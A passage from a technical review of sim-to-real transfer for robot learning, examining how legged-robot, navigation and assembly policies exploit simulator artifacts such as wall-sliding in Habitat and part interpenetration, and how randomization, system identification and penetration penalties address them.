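| Pacing, default design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | 13° | Walked |
| Pacing, no velocity estimate | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | 4° | Failed |
| Same, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | 4° | Failed |
| Trotting, default design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | 11° | Walked |
| Trotting, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | 10° | Failed |
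| Same, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | 12° | Failed |

Randomization did not fix either design. It greatly increased the delay the policies could tolerate, but they generally did no better on the other tests, even the one with extra mass, which training had varied. Only the sideways push test separates the policies that walked from those that failed, and training did not randomize pushes. With only six rows, that separation may be a coincidence.

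The failures on the robot have plausible mechanical causes. Without a velocity estimate, the pacing robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell over. Training with sideways pushes did not help, since the policy still had no velocity estimate. The stiff trotting robot sometimes kicked a foot backward before it reached the ground. Its policy was timed for contact at a particular moment, and the stiff joints carried out the planned movement even if contact came late. With soft joints, the target angle acts more like a force command, so a late contact does less harm.

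The kicking suggests that the policy relied on the simulator's contact timing, and none of the randomized parameters changed the height of the ground. But the mistimed kick might not have earned any extra simulated reward, so it may be ordinary overfitting rather than an exploit.

### When randomizing the Laikago helped

Delay was the exception, as the default policy failed once it exceeded 17 milliseconds. The researchers trained another policy with only the delay randomized, up to 20 milliseconds, and it worked with a delay of 32 milliseconds both in simulation and on the robot. The Laikago did not need this training because its own delay was under 4 milliseconds, but the Minitaur needed it because its delay was several times longer.

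Unnecessary randomization reduced speed. With all four parameters randomized, the default trotting policy reached 0.9 meters per second, compared with 1.1 without randomization, both in simulation and on the robot. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* therefore recommends testing in simulation which parameter errors a policy can't tolerate and randomizing only those parameters.

Even without dynamics randomization, the policy experienced noise during training because it added random errors to its own target angles, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do to explore. The errors had a standard deviation of about 0.08 radians, which at $k_p=40$ corresponds to a torque of about 3.3 newton-meters. This noise resembles the random forces on the Sawyer arm and may similarly have discouraged finely tuned behavior. The researchers also adapted the deployment to the hardware by updating the targets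 every 4 milliseconds instead of every 26, smoothing them with a filter, and correcting the velocity estimate by hand when the robot drifted.

### Who gets the credit for a transfer?

The Laikago policies trained without randomization walked across a real floor, which has no simulator artifacts, so they did not depend critically on any. If the team had randomized from the start, the robot would have trotted at 0.9 meters per second and observers would naturally have credited randomization, perhaps for stopping the policy from exploiting the simulator, even though there was no critical exploit to remove. A successful transfer with randomization is therefore weak evidence that randomization removed anything, unless a comparable policy without it fails.

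Policies trained without randomization do sometimes fail on real robots. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained without randomization or noise. It survived about as often in simulation as the other policies, but on the real bicycle it vibrated strongly and fell at once. Here randomization and noise together made the transfer work. As in OpenAI's puck experiment, the failure alone doesn't show whether the policy relied on simulator artifacts or failed only because it hadn't been trained with noise and variation.

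A study can credit randomization with removing an exploit only if it shows that the unrandomized policy used an artifact, that this caused the failure, and that the randomized policy no longer used it. The Minitaur study comes closer than most because it identifies the artifacts and shows that correcting them made transfer possible. That result supports fixing the simulator, but it doesn't show that randomization would have had the same effect with the original motor model.

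A policy can use an artifact for part of its simulated performance and still walk without it, which limits what the Laikago result shows. In simulation, the trotting policies climbed slopes of about 11 degrees and the pacing policies 13, but the one policy of each kind that the team tested on the robot climbed only 4. The trotting robot's tolerance of mass and delay nearly matched the simulation, though. Climbing was easier in the simulator, possibly because of grip, motor strength or the velocity estimate, but the researchers did not identify the cause. They also expect larger gaps between simulation and the robot for jumping and galloping.

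### Springy legs and wrong leg lengths

Randomization might matter more for a robot that is hard to model. In *Body Randomization Reduces the Sim-to-Real Gap for Compliant Quadruped Locomotion* (2019), Vandesompele, Urbain and colleagues tested this on Tigrillo, a 950-gram robot with motors at the hips and unpowered, spring-loaded knees. They first adjusted the simulator until its knee sensors responded to test movements like the real ones. One setting they adjusted was how far a foot could sink into the ground before the physics engine applied an opposing force.

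An evolutionary algorithm then searched for gaits that carried the robot as far as possible in 10 seconds. The researchers varied the stiffness of the springs, the friction of the feet and the balance of mass between front and back. They used five levels of variation, including none, and ran five searches at each level. They kept the depth at which the ground pushed back at its calibrated value.

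Gaits evolved without randomization went furthest in the unchanged simulator. On the robot, two of these five gaits worked, compared with 16 of the 20 evolved with randomization. The others shuffled in place or kept falling. If randomization had no effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise about 11% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. The amount of randomization mattered little until it became extreme, when no gait worked.

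These controllers repeated a rhythm without sensor input, so they could not have identified the simulator and switched behavior. Training with randomization had to produce one movement that worked across the whole range. The gaits trained without randomization could have exploited the simulated ground, but a movement tuned to one exact spring stiffness would fail in the same way. In simulation, changing the springs affected distance more than changing friction or mass distribution did.

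In *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation*, Exarchos, Jiang and colleagues (2020) randomized the lengths of the robot's legs, which engineers can measure easily, although uncertain parameters are the more obvious choice. They trained a simulated Laikago with each leg segment between 0.5 and 1.5 times its real length. They compared this with randomized dynamics, using ranges from earlier work on a real robot, and with no randomization. They tested the policies on a Laikago with normal legs in modified simulators.

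| Test | No randomization | Randomized dynamics | Randomized leg lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged simulator | 9458 | 8346 | 9141 |
| One leg with half its maximum torque | 597 | 8010 | 7463 |
| Motors that weaken at speed | 4980 | 5635 | 5112 |
| Shifted zero angles in the joints | 79 | 220 | 5401 |
| Deformable floor | 1636 | 1122 | 5795 |
| Soft floor that the feet sink into | 1368 | 508 | 7305 |

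Randomizing the dynamics raised returns when the motors had problems but not when the joints' zero angles were shifted, and on both unfamiliar floors it gave lower returns than no randomization. Randomizing leg lengths slightly lowered returns in the unchanged simulator but raised them in all five modified ones, even though training had not varied the floor or the joints' zero angles.

Exarchos and colleagues suggest that leg lengths have broader effects than friction, which matters only in certain contacts. In the simulator equation given at the start, leg lengths change the inertia $M$, the gravity and rotation terms $b$, and the matrix $J$ that carries contact forces to the joints. Legs of different lengths also touch the ground at different moments, so a policy trained on many lengths can't rely on exact contact timing, which was the weakness of the stiff trotting policies. That would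 explain the results on soft floors, but the researchers did not test either explanation.

This is the most encouraging result here for removing exploits without first listing the artifacts. Varying one known quantity protected the policy against changes in contact that were absent from training. But the researchers ran every test in one physics engine and none on a real robot. They also trained three policies per method and reported whichever scored best in each test, which favors methods with erratic results. An exploit that works with legs of any length would also survive this training.

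In another experiment, the policy received the leg lengths as an input. Exarchos and colleagues searched for the input values that worked best in each modified simulator, though the robot's actual legs never changed. The average return over the five modified simulators was 2204 with the true lengths and 7248 after 30 trials with false ones. The search used the leg-length input to choose among different ways of walking, so the best values did not have to match the robot's actual legs.

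### Measuring the motors instead

The real robot may lie outside the randomized ranges, as *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) also notes. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which studies the Unitree Go1 quadruped, combines randomization with a neural network that imitates the real motors. It reports significant trouble transferring policies to the real robot before the network was added.

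Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, dropped dynamics randomization altogether. They hung the robot in the air, moved its joints for about 20 seconds and recorded the angles. An evolutionary search over 4,096 parallel simulators then found 49 parameters for a robot with twelve joints: the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. Training still varied pushes, ground friction and terrain.

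Bjelonic and colleagues trained three policies for ANYmal, a quadruped weighing about 50 kilograms, with the same rewards and no dynamics randomization. The policy trained in the uncorrected simulator lost its balance when walking forward, and a crane caught the robot. The policy trained in the fitted simulator walked at about 0.85 meters per second when commanded to walk at 1 meter per second, as did the policy trained with a neural network model of the motors. They did not train a policy in the uncorrected simulator with wide randomization, so the experiment does not show whether randomization could replace the measurements. They argue that the randomization would have to be heavy, and heavier still for faster steps.

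The recordings include no ground contact, so the fit could not correct the physics engine's contact rules. The robot still walked, so errors in simulating the motors evidently mattered more for this task than errors in simulating contact.

In the same study, a running policy for ANYmal used a simulator artifact and still transferred. It reached about 4 meters per second in simulation but only about 3 on the robot, because the real battery limits the current to 32 amperes and the simulator had no such limit. Testing only whether the robot ran would have missed this. Randomizing joint friction or mass would not have added the current limit, and the fitted parameters did not include it either.

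Bjelonic and colleagues also credit training without randomization for ANYmal's straighter knees and 32% lower energy use per unit of weight and distance. But they compared it with an older version of the robot running a different controller, so other changes may have contributed.

### Wider ranges against better estimates

*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly on a real Unitree Go2 quadruped carrying a 4.7-kilogram load, about a third of its own weight. The baseline policy trained with moderate randomization, which included varying body mass by up to 20% either way. Another policy trained with ranges about twice as wide. Two more kept moderate ranges but centered them on parameters estimated from the robot's recorded movements. For the second of these, the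 team first calculated which commands would make the movements most informative. Each number is the error on the real robot relative to the baseline.

| Training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Following speeds | Tilting the body | Humanoid following speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate ranges | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wide ranges | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Estimated parameters | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
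| Estimated from informative movements | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 | not tested |

Wider randomization ranges made both jumps much worse and helped only with tilting, while estimating the parameters helped in every task. But the policies with estimated parameters also trained with a better motor model. Simulators usually let a policy have any torque up to a fixed limit, whereas real motors deliver less than the commanded torque when the demand is high. In the fitted model, this loss was 20 to 26% near the maximum for the thigh and calf joints. The policy with wide ranges trained without the loss, so overly strong motors were an artifact shared by all its training simulations. In a separate comparison of motor models, including the loss, with different values for different joints, reduced the error by 45% in the forward jump and 24% in the turning jump.

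The estimates were useful but inaccurate. They put the loaded body's mass at 9.4 kilograms, but its listed mass plus the load is 11.6. They also raised its resistance to rolling sideways about sixteenfold, an increase that Sobanbabu and colleagues say the load can't fully explain. Errors in some parameters probably compensated for errors in others, much as false leg lengths helped the simulated Laikago. Such a fit can improve transfer for movements like the recorded ones but fail for others.

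Better estimates can't correct an error in the structure of the simulator's equations. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, therefore replace the equations with a neural network. They train the network in randomized simulation, then adjust it to recordings from a two-legged robot under new conditions, including a load of up to 80% of the robot's weight and an oiled floor. Finally, they continue training the policy inside the network.

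With a learned simulator, the policy can again exploit errors, this time in states that the recordings don't cover. Dai and colleagues record several different policies, including some with added noise, to cover more states, and they limit how far the new policy can move from the old one. They also run several prediction networks and use disagreement between them to identify states where the model is unreliable, which discourages the policy from exploiting errors there. But the networks share most of their structure and all their data, so they could make the same mistake without disagreeing, and the policy could then exploit it.

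## Navigation agents that slid along walls

Habitat is a simulator in which agents learn to find their way through 3D scans of real buildings. It constrains the agent's movement with a *navigation mesh*, a map of the floor positions where the agent's body fits, instead of calculating contact forces. If a forward step would end outside the mesh, Habitat by default moves the agent to a nearby point on the mesh, so the agent slides along the wall instead of stopping. Video games use the same rule because it makes characters easier to steer.

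Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found in *Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?* that trained agents slid along walls to take shortcuts. Their real robot stops when its bump sensors detect contact, so the sliding is a simulator artifact. The simulator's sliding rule is either on or off, and changing friction, mass or delay doesn't affect it.

### How the path measure rewarded a slide

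In *PointGoal navigation*, an agent must reach given coordinates in a building it has never seen. Kadian and colleagues let it move forward 25 centimeters, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. The usual score is *success weighted by path length* (SPL). Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, write it for one episode as

$$\text{SPL} = S\cdot\frac{l}{\max(p,\,l)}$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $l$ is the length of the shortest possible path, and $p$ is the length of the agent's path.

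Habitat measures each step of $p$ as a straight line from the old position to the new one. This is correct along a flat wall but too short at a corner. Suppose a slide takes the agent from 15 centimeters before a right-angled corner to 20 centimeters past it. The agent travels 35 centimeters around the corner, but Habitat records 25, the length of a straight line through the obstacle. The shortest path $l$ has to go around the obstacle, so $p$ can be less than $l$.

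The SPL formula caps the score at 1, so sliding can't raise it above that of a perfect path, but it can offset detours elsewhere. If the shortest path is 10 meters and the agent travels 11, its SPL is 0.91. If sliding keeps half a meter of that travel from being counted, the SPL rises to 0.95.

Kadian and colleagues describe SPL as the metric the agent optimizes, but a training reward can favor sliding in another way. In *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020) used the same training algorithm with a reward of 1 for success, plus any reduction in the remaining distance, minus 0.01 per step, so an agent gains by saving steps. If it walks into a wall at 45 degrees, it slides about 18 centimeters along it, whereas an agent that had to stop would waste that step and then need more steps to turn. Sliding can therefore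 increase the reward even along flat walls, where Habitat measures the path correctly.

### Nine models and 810 runs

Kadian and colleagues tested nine models on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a room of 6.5 by 10 meters. They arranged tall cardboard boxes in three layouts and scanned each layout into the Habitat simulator. Every model attempted five routes per layout, three times each, both in simulation and on the robot, for a total of 810 runs. The runs on the robot took about 40 hours.

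To measure how well simulated scores predict real ones, they used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two, which they call the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*:

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

Here $s_i$ and $r_i$ are the scores of model $i$ in simulation and reality, and $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the averages over all nine models. A value near 1 means that models with higher simulated scores also tend to do better on the robot.

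| Test simulator | Correlation for success | Correlation for SPL | Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on, no movement noise | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off, no movement noise | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

The first row uses essentially the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition. Kadian and colleagues tested the same policies in both rows and changed only the simulator. The higher correlation therefore means that the simulator became a better test, not that any policy became better at transferring.

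With sliding on, all but one of the models succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their success on the robot varied widely. The simulated scores were too similar to predict much about performance on the robot. This could have happened because the models took shortcuts through corners, or just because clumsy driving rarely caused a run to fail in the simulator.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers tried 22 combinations of sliding and noise and reported the one with the highest correlation for the same nine models. With so few models, a rough 95% interval is 0.41 to 0.97 for the higher success correlation and −0.55 to 0.75 for the lower one.

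### Did the sliding policies fail on the robot?

Kadian and colleagues write that policies exploiting sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", and Batra and colleagues repeat the claim. Each model's average SPL doesn't support the claim well. In the table, a noise level of 1 means movement errors as large as those measured on a real LoCoBot.

| Input | Training | Real robot | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off |
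|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | Sliding off, noise 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth camera | Sliding off, noise 1 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth camera | Sliding on, no noise | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth estimated from color | Sliding off, noise 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Depth estimated from color | Sliding off, noise 1 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Depth estimated from color | Sliding on, no noise | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
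| Color camera | Sliding off, noise 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Color camera | Sliding off, noise 1 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Color camera | Sliding on, no noise | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

On the robot, the three models trained with sliding averaged 0.61, as did the three trained without sliding at full noise. The three trained without sliding at half noise averaged 0.48. Among the models that used only a color camera, the one trained with sliding did best by a wide margin.

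No model was trained with both noise and sliding, so the study can't show whether noise alone would have stopped agents from exploiting the slide. It also can't separate the effect of sliding from that of noise, because every model was trained with one or the other.

Comparing the last two columns directly tests whether the models relied on the artifact. Turning sliding off lowered the average score of the models trained with it by 0.20, but it also lowered the average of the other six by 0.13. Agents that had never trained with sliding evidently benefited from it too when they bumped into something. The model trained on estimated depth with sliding dropped the most, from 0.80 to 0.44. In the hardest layout it dropped from 0.81 to 0.27, yet it scored 0.58 there on the real robot.

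One possible reason is that a simulated agent without noise can repeat a blocked step forever from exactly the same spot, while a real robot's small movement errors may free it, but nobody tested this. The room may also have offered few useful shortcuts. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) points out that the room's obstacles were large boxes and that it had no doors or other bottlenecks. Policies that rely on sliding may fail much more often in a cluttered home. Kadian and colleagues illustrate the exploit with an example path but don't report how often each policy used it.

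### Why movement noise leaves the slide in place

Habitat adds movement noise in two steps. It first carries out the command perfectly, which gives a position $(\bar x,\bar y)$ and a heading $\bar\theta$. It then adds random errors drawn from a bell curve fitted to measurements of a real robot:

$$(x,\,y,\,\theta) = (\bar x + m\,\Delta x,\ \ \bar y + m\,\Delta y,\ \ \bar\theta + m\,\Delta\theta)$$

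The multiplier $m$ is the noise level in the table. Noise changes where the agent is and which way it faces when it reaches a wall, but the collision rule stays the same in every episode. Sliding is therefore a shared artifact, like the movement rule that let hide-and-seek agents surf on boxes.

Noise can still discourage an exploit that needs precision, but sliding needs very little precision. An agent that aims to hit a wall at 45 degrees but hits it at anywhere from 40 to 50 degrees still slides 16 to 19 centimeters. Noise may even increase sliding, because it causes collisions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (2021) used LoCoBot's noise with sliding disabled, and the noise led to collisions about 11% of the time. With sliding enabled, the agent could have kept moving by sliding after those collisions.

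Noise is more useful once sliding is off. A collision then wastes a step, so an agent that can't control its movements exactly benefits from keeping its distance from walls. This could be why, for all three kinds of input, the models trained at full noise did better on the robot than those trained at half noise.

### Randomizing the rule or switching it off

An engineer could randomize the collision rule, for example by having the simulator choose at random whether the agent slides or stops. In Jakobi's terms, this treats sliding as an implementation aspect and makes it unreliable. If the simulator chooses again at every collision, cutting a corner helps only when the agent slides often enough to make up for the steps it loses by stopping.

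Randomizing the dynamics only once per episode, which is the usual practice, would give less protection. Kadian and colleagues' policies have an LSTM memory, so they could change their behavior after one bump into a wall, like the hypothetical robot that tests the floor.

Anyone who knows enough to randomize the sliding rule can also find out what the real robot does on contact and set the simulator to match. Kadian and colleagues modified Habitat so that agents stop on contact, and the organizers of the 2020 Habitat Challenge adopted that setting. In *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021) likewise disabled sliding throughout and varied only the noise in sensors and movements. Randomizing the rule makes more sense when the robot's behavior on contact is uncertain, as with a round robot without bump sensors,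 which might well slip along a smooth wall. *Image2Sim* (2026) describes a newer simulator that deliberately includes sliding, which the paper calls physically plausible.

The challenge results don't show how much the change alone lowered success rates. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the 2020 winner succeeded in only 28% of episodes, but the organizers had also added noise and removed the sensor that told agents their position. The 2021 winner reached 96% under the stricter rules.

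### A published method with sliding still on

In *image-goal navigation*, instead of coordinates, the agent receives a photograph taken at its destination and must compare it with its own camera image to work out where to go. DEBiT, one of the best methods, uses a large vision network that first learns to estimate the relative position of two cameras from their images. FGPrompt, a much smaller network trained only by reinforcement learning, had a reported success rate of 92%, close to DEBiT's 94%.

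Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, examined the published code of six navigation methods. Five switched sliding off. FGPrompt's code left Habitat's default in place, and the researchers confirmed this by running it. They then trained both designs themselves with each setting. These are success rates in simulated buildings that the agents had not seen in training:

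| Training and test | FGPrompt's design | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Trained and tested without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Trained with sliding, tested without | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Trained with sliding, then without, tested without | 65.7% | 79.6% |

The fall from 83.6% to 31.7% has two causes. The agent trained with sliding lost 29 points when it was tested without sliding, which is a better measure of its dependence on the artifact than the full fall. In most of its failures in that test, it got stuck and ran out of time far from the goal. The remaining 23 points come from training, since an agent trained without sliding did even worse.

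Practice with sliding, though unrealistic, therefore gave FGPrompt's design a better agent for the realistic setting without sliding. Monaci and colleagues suggest that an untrained agent that can't slide keeps getting stuck and rarely sees the goal, so it gets little practice at comparing images. Tests of the vision network's features fit this explanation. A small added network using those features could estimate the goal's relative position to within 2 meters and 20 degrees for 41.6% of image pairs when the features were learned with sliding, compared with 31.9% when they were learned without it. DEBiT's vision network had already learned this skill, and DEBiT did best when it trained without sliding from the start.

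This might also explain why Kadian and colleagues' color-camera model did so well on the robot after training with sliding, since it had to learn the most from its images. Monaci and colleagues ran no trials on a real robot, so it is unclear whether training first with sliding and then without it would help on one.

### Shortcuts or no way to get unstuck

Tests of agents that follow written directions indicate that an agent can depend on sliding without having learned any shortcut. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) ran six such published agents in Habitat with sliding on and off. Success rates were 12 to 36 percentage points lower without sliding. OmniNav, the best agent with sliding, dropped from 67.5% to 31.4% and ranked third without it. Of the runs that succeeded with sliding, 44 to 91% of those that involved contact failed without it, compared with 11 to 42% of those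 that did not involve contact.

The researchers then added a small program that blocks forward steps likely to cause a collision and turns the agent toward open space. Without retraining, five of the agents regained between 49 and 81% of the success they had lost, mostly in episodes where they had previously been stuck. The recovery would likely have been much smaller if the agents had failed mainly because they lost shortcuts through corners. Of the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed that report standard results for this task, only three state whether sliding was on.

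## Assembly robots and parts that pass through each other

In simulators for robotic assembly, solid parts can overlap. This artifact is harder to remove than Habitat's sliding rule, which an engineer can switch off with one setting. A robot that has to put a peg into a hole might learn to push the peg through the wall of the hole instead of lining it up. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured this overlap during training and penalized it, and they chose not to randomize the dynamics.

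### How a peg gets into the wall

Narang, Storey and colleagues (2022) built the simulator, described in *Factory*, to run about a thousand assemblies at once on a single graphics processor. It stores a part's shape as a *signed distance field*, a grid of distances to the part's surface, with negative values inside the part. It finds contacts by looking up points on the other part in this grid.

The simulator checks for contacts only once per time step. *IndustReal* used 120 steps per second, so a peg moving at 10 centimeters per second travels 0.8 millimeters between checks. The holes were only 0.5 to 0.6 millimeters wider than the pegs, so a peg can be inside the wall before the simulator detects contact.

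The simulator then has to push the parts apart. To save time, it merges similar contacts, which reduced 576 contacts to 46 in one peg-in-hole test. It also stops its solver after a fixed number of passes through the contacts (four for the peg), even if some overlap remains. The solver needs several passes because it corrects the contacts one after another, and each correction can disturb the earlier ones. Smaller steps and more passes would reduce the overlap but slow down training.

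A policy can earn reward when simulated parts overlap because the success test doesn't check for overlap. A peg counts as inserted if it is within 3 millimeters of the bottom of the hole and close enough to its target position, even if it passed through another part to get there.

Narang and colleagues noted that learning agents "reveal and exploit any inaccuracies or instabilities in the simulator", and they took successful training as evidence that their simulator was robust. This is weak evidence because a policy that learned to push parts through each other would also appear to train successfully.

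### The simulation-aware policy update

Tang and colleagues call their remedy a *simulation-aware policy update*. For each training episode, it works like this:

1. Sample 1,000 points on and inside the peg.
2. Find the points that lie inside the material around the hole, and calculate how far each is from the nearest surface.
3. Take the largest of these distances as the penetration depth $d$.
4. If $d$ is more than 1 millimeter, leave the episode's return out of the policy update.
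5. Otherwise, multiply the return by a weight that shrinks as the peg penetrates deeper.

The weight is

$$w = 1-\tanh\left(\frac{d}{\epsilon_d}\right)$$

where $\epsilon_d$ sets how quickly the weight falls. With $\epsilon_d$ at 1 millimeter, for example, an episode without overlap keeps its full return, one with a depth of 0.5 millimeters keeps 54%, and one at the limit keeps 24%. If pushing through the wall earned 130 and a clean insertion earned 100, as with the gaits of the invented walking robot, the exploit would become the worse choice at a depth of about 0.24 millimeters.

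The policy learns nothing from an episode that is left out, so the behavior in it isn't punished. Deep penetration becomes rarer only as other behavior earns reward. The weight, by contrast, directly favors shallow contact, provided that the return is positive. The return should be positive here, since the main reward is minus the logarithm of a small distance.

Unlike randomization, this method can work on a shared artifact. But, as with Jakobi's implementation aspects, someone has to identify the artifact and then write a program that measures it.

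### Less penetration or better learning?

Tang and colleagues trained peg-insertion policies with both steps, with each step alone, and with neither. They tested each policy in simulation with 5 random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. They calculated success rates under five limits on penetration, from 0.5 millimeters to no limit.

The policy trained with both steps had a success rate between 84.9% and 87.6% at every limit. The baseline and the two policies trained with a single step stayed below 40% under the strictest limit and with no limit.

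The baseline failed most of its trials even when successes with penetration counted, so it had not mastered the exploit. It may still have used overlap in some of its successes. The improvement therefore came at least partly from better learning. One possible reason is that deep overlap produces erratic forces, so the excluded episodes would have been misleading examples of what works. Tang and colleagues conclude that the combination was best both for learning in general and for avoiding penetration.

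It is harder to explain why either step alone helped so little. The seeds seem to have varied the tests but not the training, so each result may describe a single trained policy. If so, luck in training could explain part of the difference.

The project also used two other training methods, a new reward and a curriculum, and each method was tested with the others in place. The reward compares the peg's shape with its target position at 1,000 points. The curriculum starts some episodes with the peg partly inserted and gradually makes these easy starts rarer, but always includes hard ones.

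| Training | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| All three methods | 88.6% |
| No penalty for penetration | below 40% |
| Reward based on 4 points along the peg's axis | 15.4% |
| Reward based on 13 points along three axes | 54.2% |
| No curriculum | 66.8% |
| Ordinary curriculum, from easy to hard | 32.4% |

General strategies that used none of the three methods succeeded about 12% of the time. The choice of reward mattered at least as much as the penetration penalty, although the reward does not affect how accurate the simulated physics is.

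### Results on the real robot

Tang and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training. In one experiment, the robot started with the part in its gripper and received a target position that was wrong by up to 2 millimeters in each horizontal direction. In the other, it also had to find the part with a camera, pick it up and carry it to the hole.

| Parts | Insertion only | Whole task |
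|---|---|---|
| Pegs | 46 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Gears | 37 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Electrical plugs | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total | 83% | 89% |

None of these trials used a policy trained without the penetration penalty, so they can't show whether the penalty was necessary for transfer.

Other changes also helped. The policies at first stopped short of their targets, and removing arbitrary friction and damping from the simulator partly fixed this. On the robot, though never in training, the researchers also added each new command to the previous target position instead of the arm's actual position. If friction holds the arm back, the commands then build up until it moves. This reduced the final error in a reaching task to about 2 millimeters.

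Nearly all the pegs that entered a hole but didn't go all the way in had wedged, and nearly all the other failures were pegs that slipped in the gripper. The penalty covers only overlap between the peg and the hole, so simulated fingers could still sink into the peg and hold it more firmly than real ones. That might have hidden the slipping during training, but inaccurate friction would have the same effect, and Tang and colleagues suggest simulating friction more accurately.

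They did randomize the starting positions of the parts and the hole, and added up to 1 millimeter of error to the observed target. They left out dynamics randomization because they knew the system's dynamics well. They also argue that randomizing dynamics takes a lot of training time and effort and may reduce precision. So the experiment doesn't compare the penalty with dynamics randomization, which could have done better or worse.

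### Which contact settings would need to vary?

In a simple contact model, the force at each contact is a stiffness $K$ times the penetration depth. If $N$ contacts push in the same direction, a peg pressed against the wall with force $F$ sinks to a depth of

$$d = \frac{F}{N K}$$

Friction doesn't appear in this formula, and mass matters only through the weight it adds to $F$, about 1 newton for a 100-gram part. Randomizing friction and mass would leave the wall about as soft as before, so the randomization would have to vary stiffness and the number of contacts to change that.

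Suppose a robot must push a peg 1 millimeter into a wall to get past it, and can apply 20 newtons at a single contact. It succeeds if the wall's stiffness is at most 20 newtons per millimeter. If stiffness is drawn uniformly between 5 and 35, the robot succeeds in half of all draws, which is too few for the plain exploit to earn the higher average return, given the invented robot's returns. But a robot that can apply 40 newtons succeeds in every draw. To prevent this, the engineer would have to limit the force or extend the range to include walls too stiff for the robot's greatest force.

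A policy with memory could also press on the wall first to find out how soft it is, like the hypothetical robot that tests the floor.

Changes in the number of contacts can greatly affect whether a policy works on a real robot. In *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly*, Vuong and Pham (2023) trained a robot in MuJoCo to insert two pins at once with 0.2 millimeters of clearance. All three policies they tested succeeded every time in simulation. On the real robot, the policy trained with two contact points failed in all 20 trials, and the one trained with four succeeded in all 20. The third used ten contact points, with their combined stiffness capped so that extra contacts didn't make the wall harder, and succeeded in 19.

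Vuong and Pham suggest that two contacts were too few because the pins usually touch the holes at four points during insertion. The first policy may have relied on the missing contacts to slide the pins in, or it may just have trained with the wrong forces. Either way, whether the policy transferred depended on a setting that dynamics randomization normally leaves fixed, and Vuong and Pham corrected it rather than randomizing it.

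Very stiff walls also interfere with training. In a simpler task with one pin, six or more contacts without the cap made the simulation unstable, and training no longer reached full success. If an engineer randomized stiffness widely enough to prevent the exploit, some of the sampled values might make the simulation too unstable to learn from.

The simulator in *IndustReal* limits overlap between parts through its solver, so the settings to vary would include the number of solver passes, the time step, the resolution of the distance grid and the number of contacts it keeps. Errors in these settings mostly produce too much overlap, because coarser settings leave more of it and real metal parts have practically none. The correct behavior is known, as with Habitat's sliding rule, so it seems better to simulate it as closely as computing resources allow and penalize any remaining overlap than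 to vary the settings.

### Published ranges for contact

Some researchers have randomized contact properties without giving penetration as a reason. *Variable Compliance Control for Robotic Peg-in-Hole Assembly* (2020) varied the stiffness of object surfaces so that the robot would learn to adjust its force controller to different conditions. *TRANSIC* (2024) varied the friction, bounciness and compliance of objects to make its policies generally more robust. It remains an open question whether randomizing over such ranges would stop a robot from pushing through walls.

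Recent work on insertion often keeps these settings fixed. *Beyond Binary* (2026) randomizes mass, friction, starting positions and sensing errors in its peg-in-hole task, but not solver settings. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) uses 32 solver passes for the hand and a single value for the distance at which contacts begin. It also nudges objects with a brief random force instead of placing them directly at random positions, where they could start out overlapping the hand.

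A policy can transfer to a real robot without a penetration penalty in its reward. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used the same contact simulator with randomized dynamics and observations, and its published reward has no term for overlap. The policies inserted real parts with a clearance of 0.02 millimeters, and one policy succeeded in 95% of trials across eight unfamiliar tasks. The policy also received force readings from the fingertips, which let it detect when a part was caught and search for the opening, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of randomization from that of touch.

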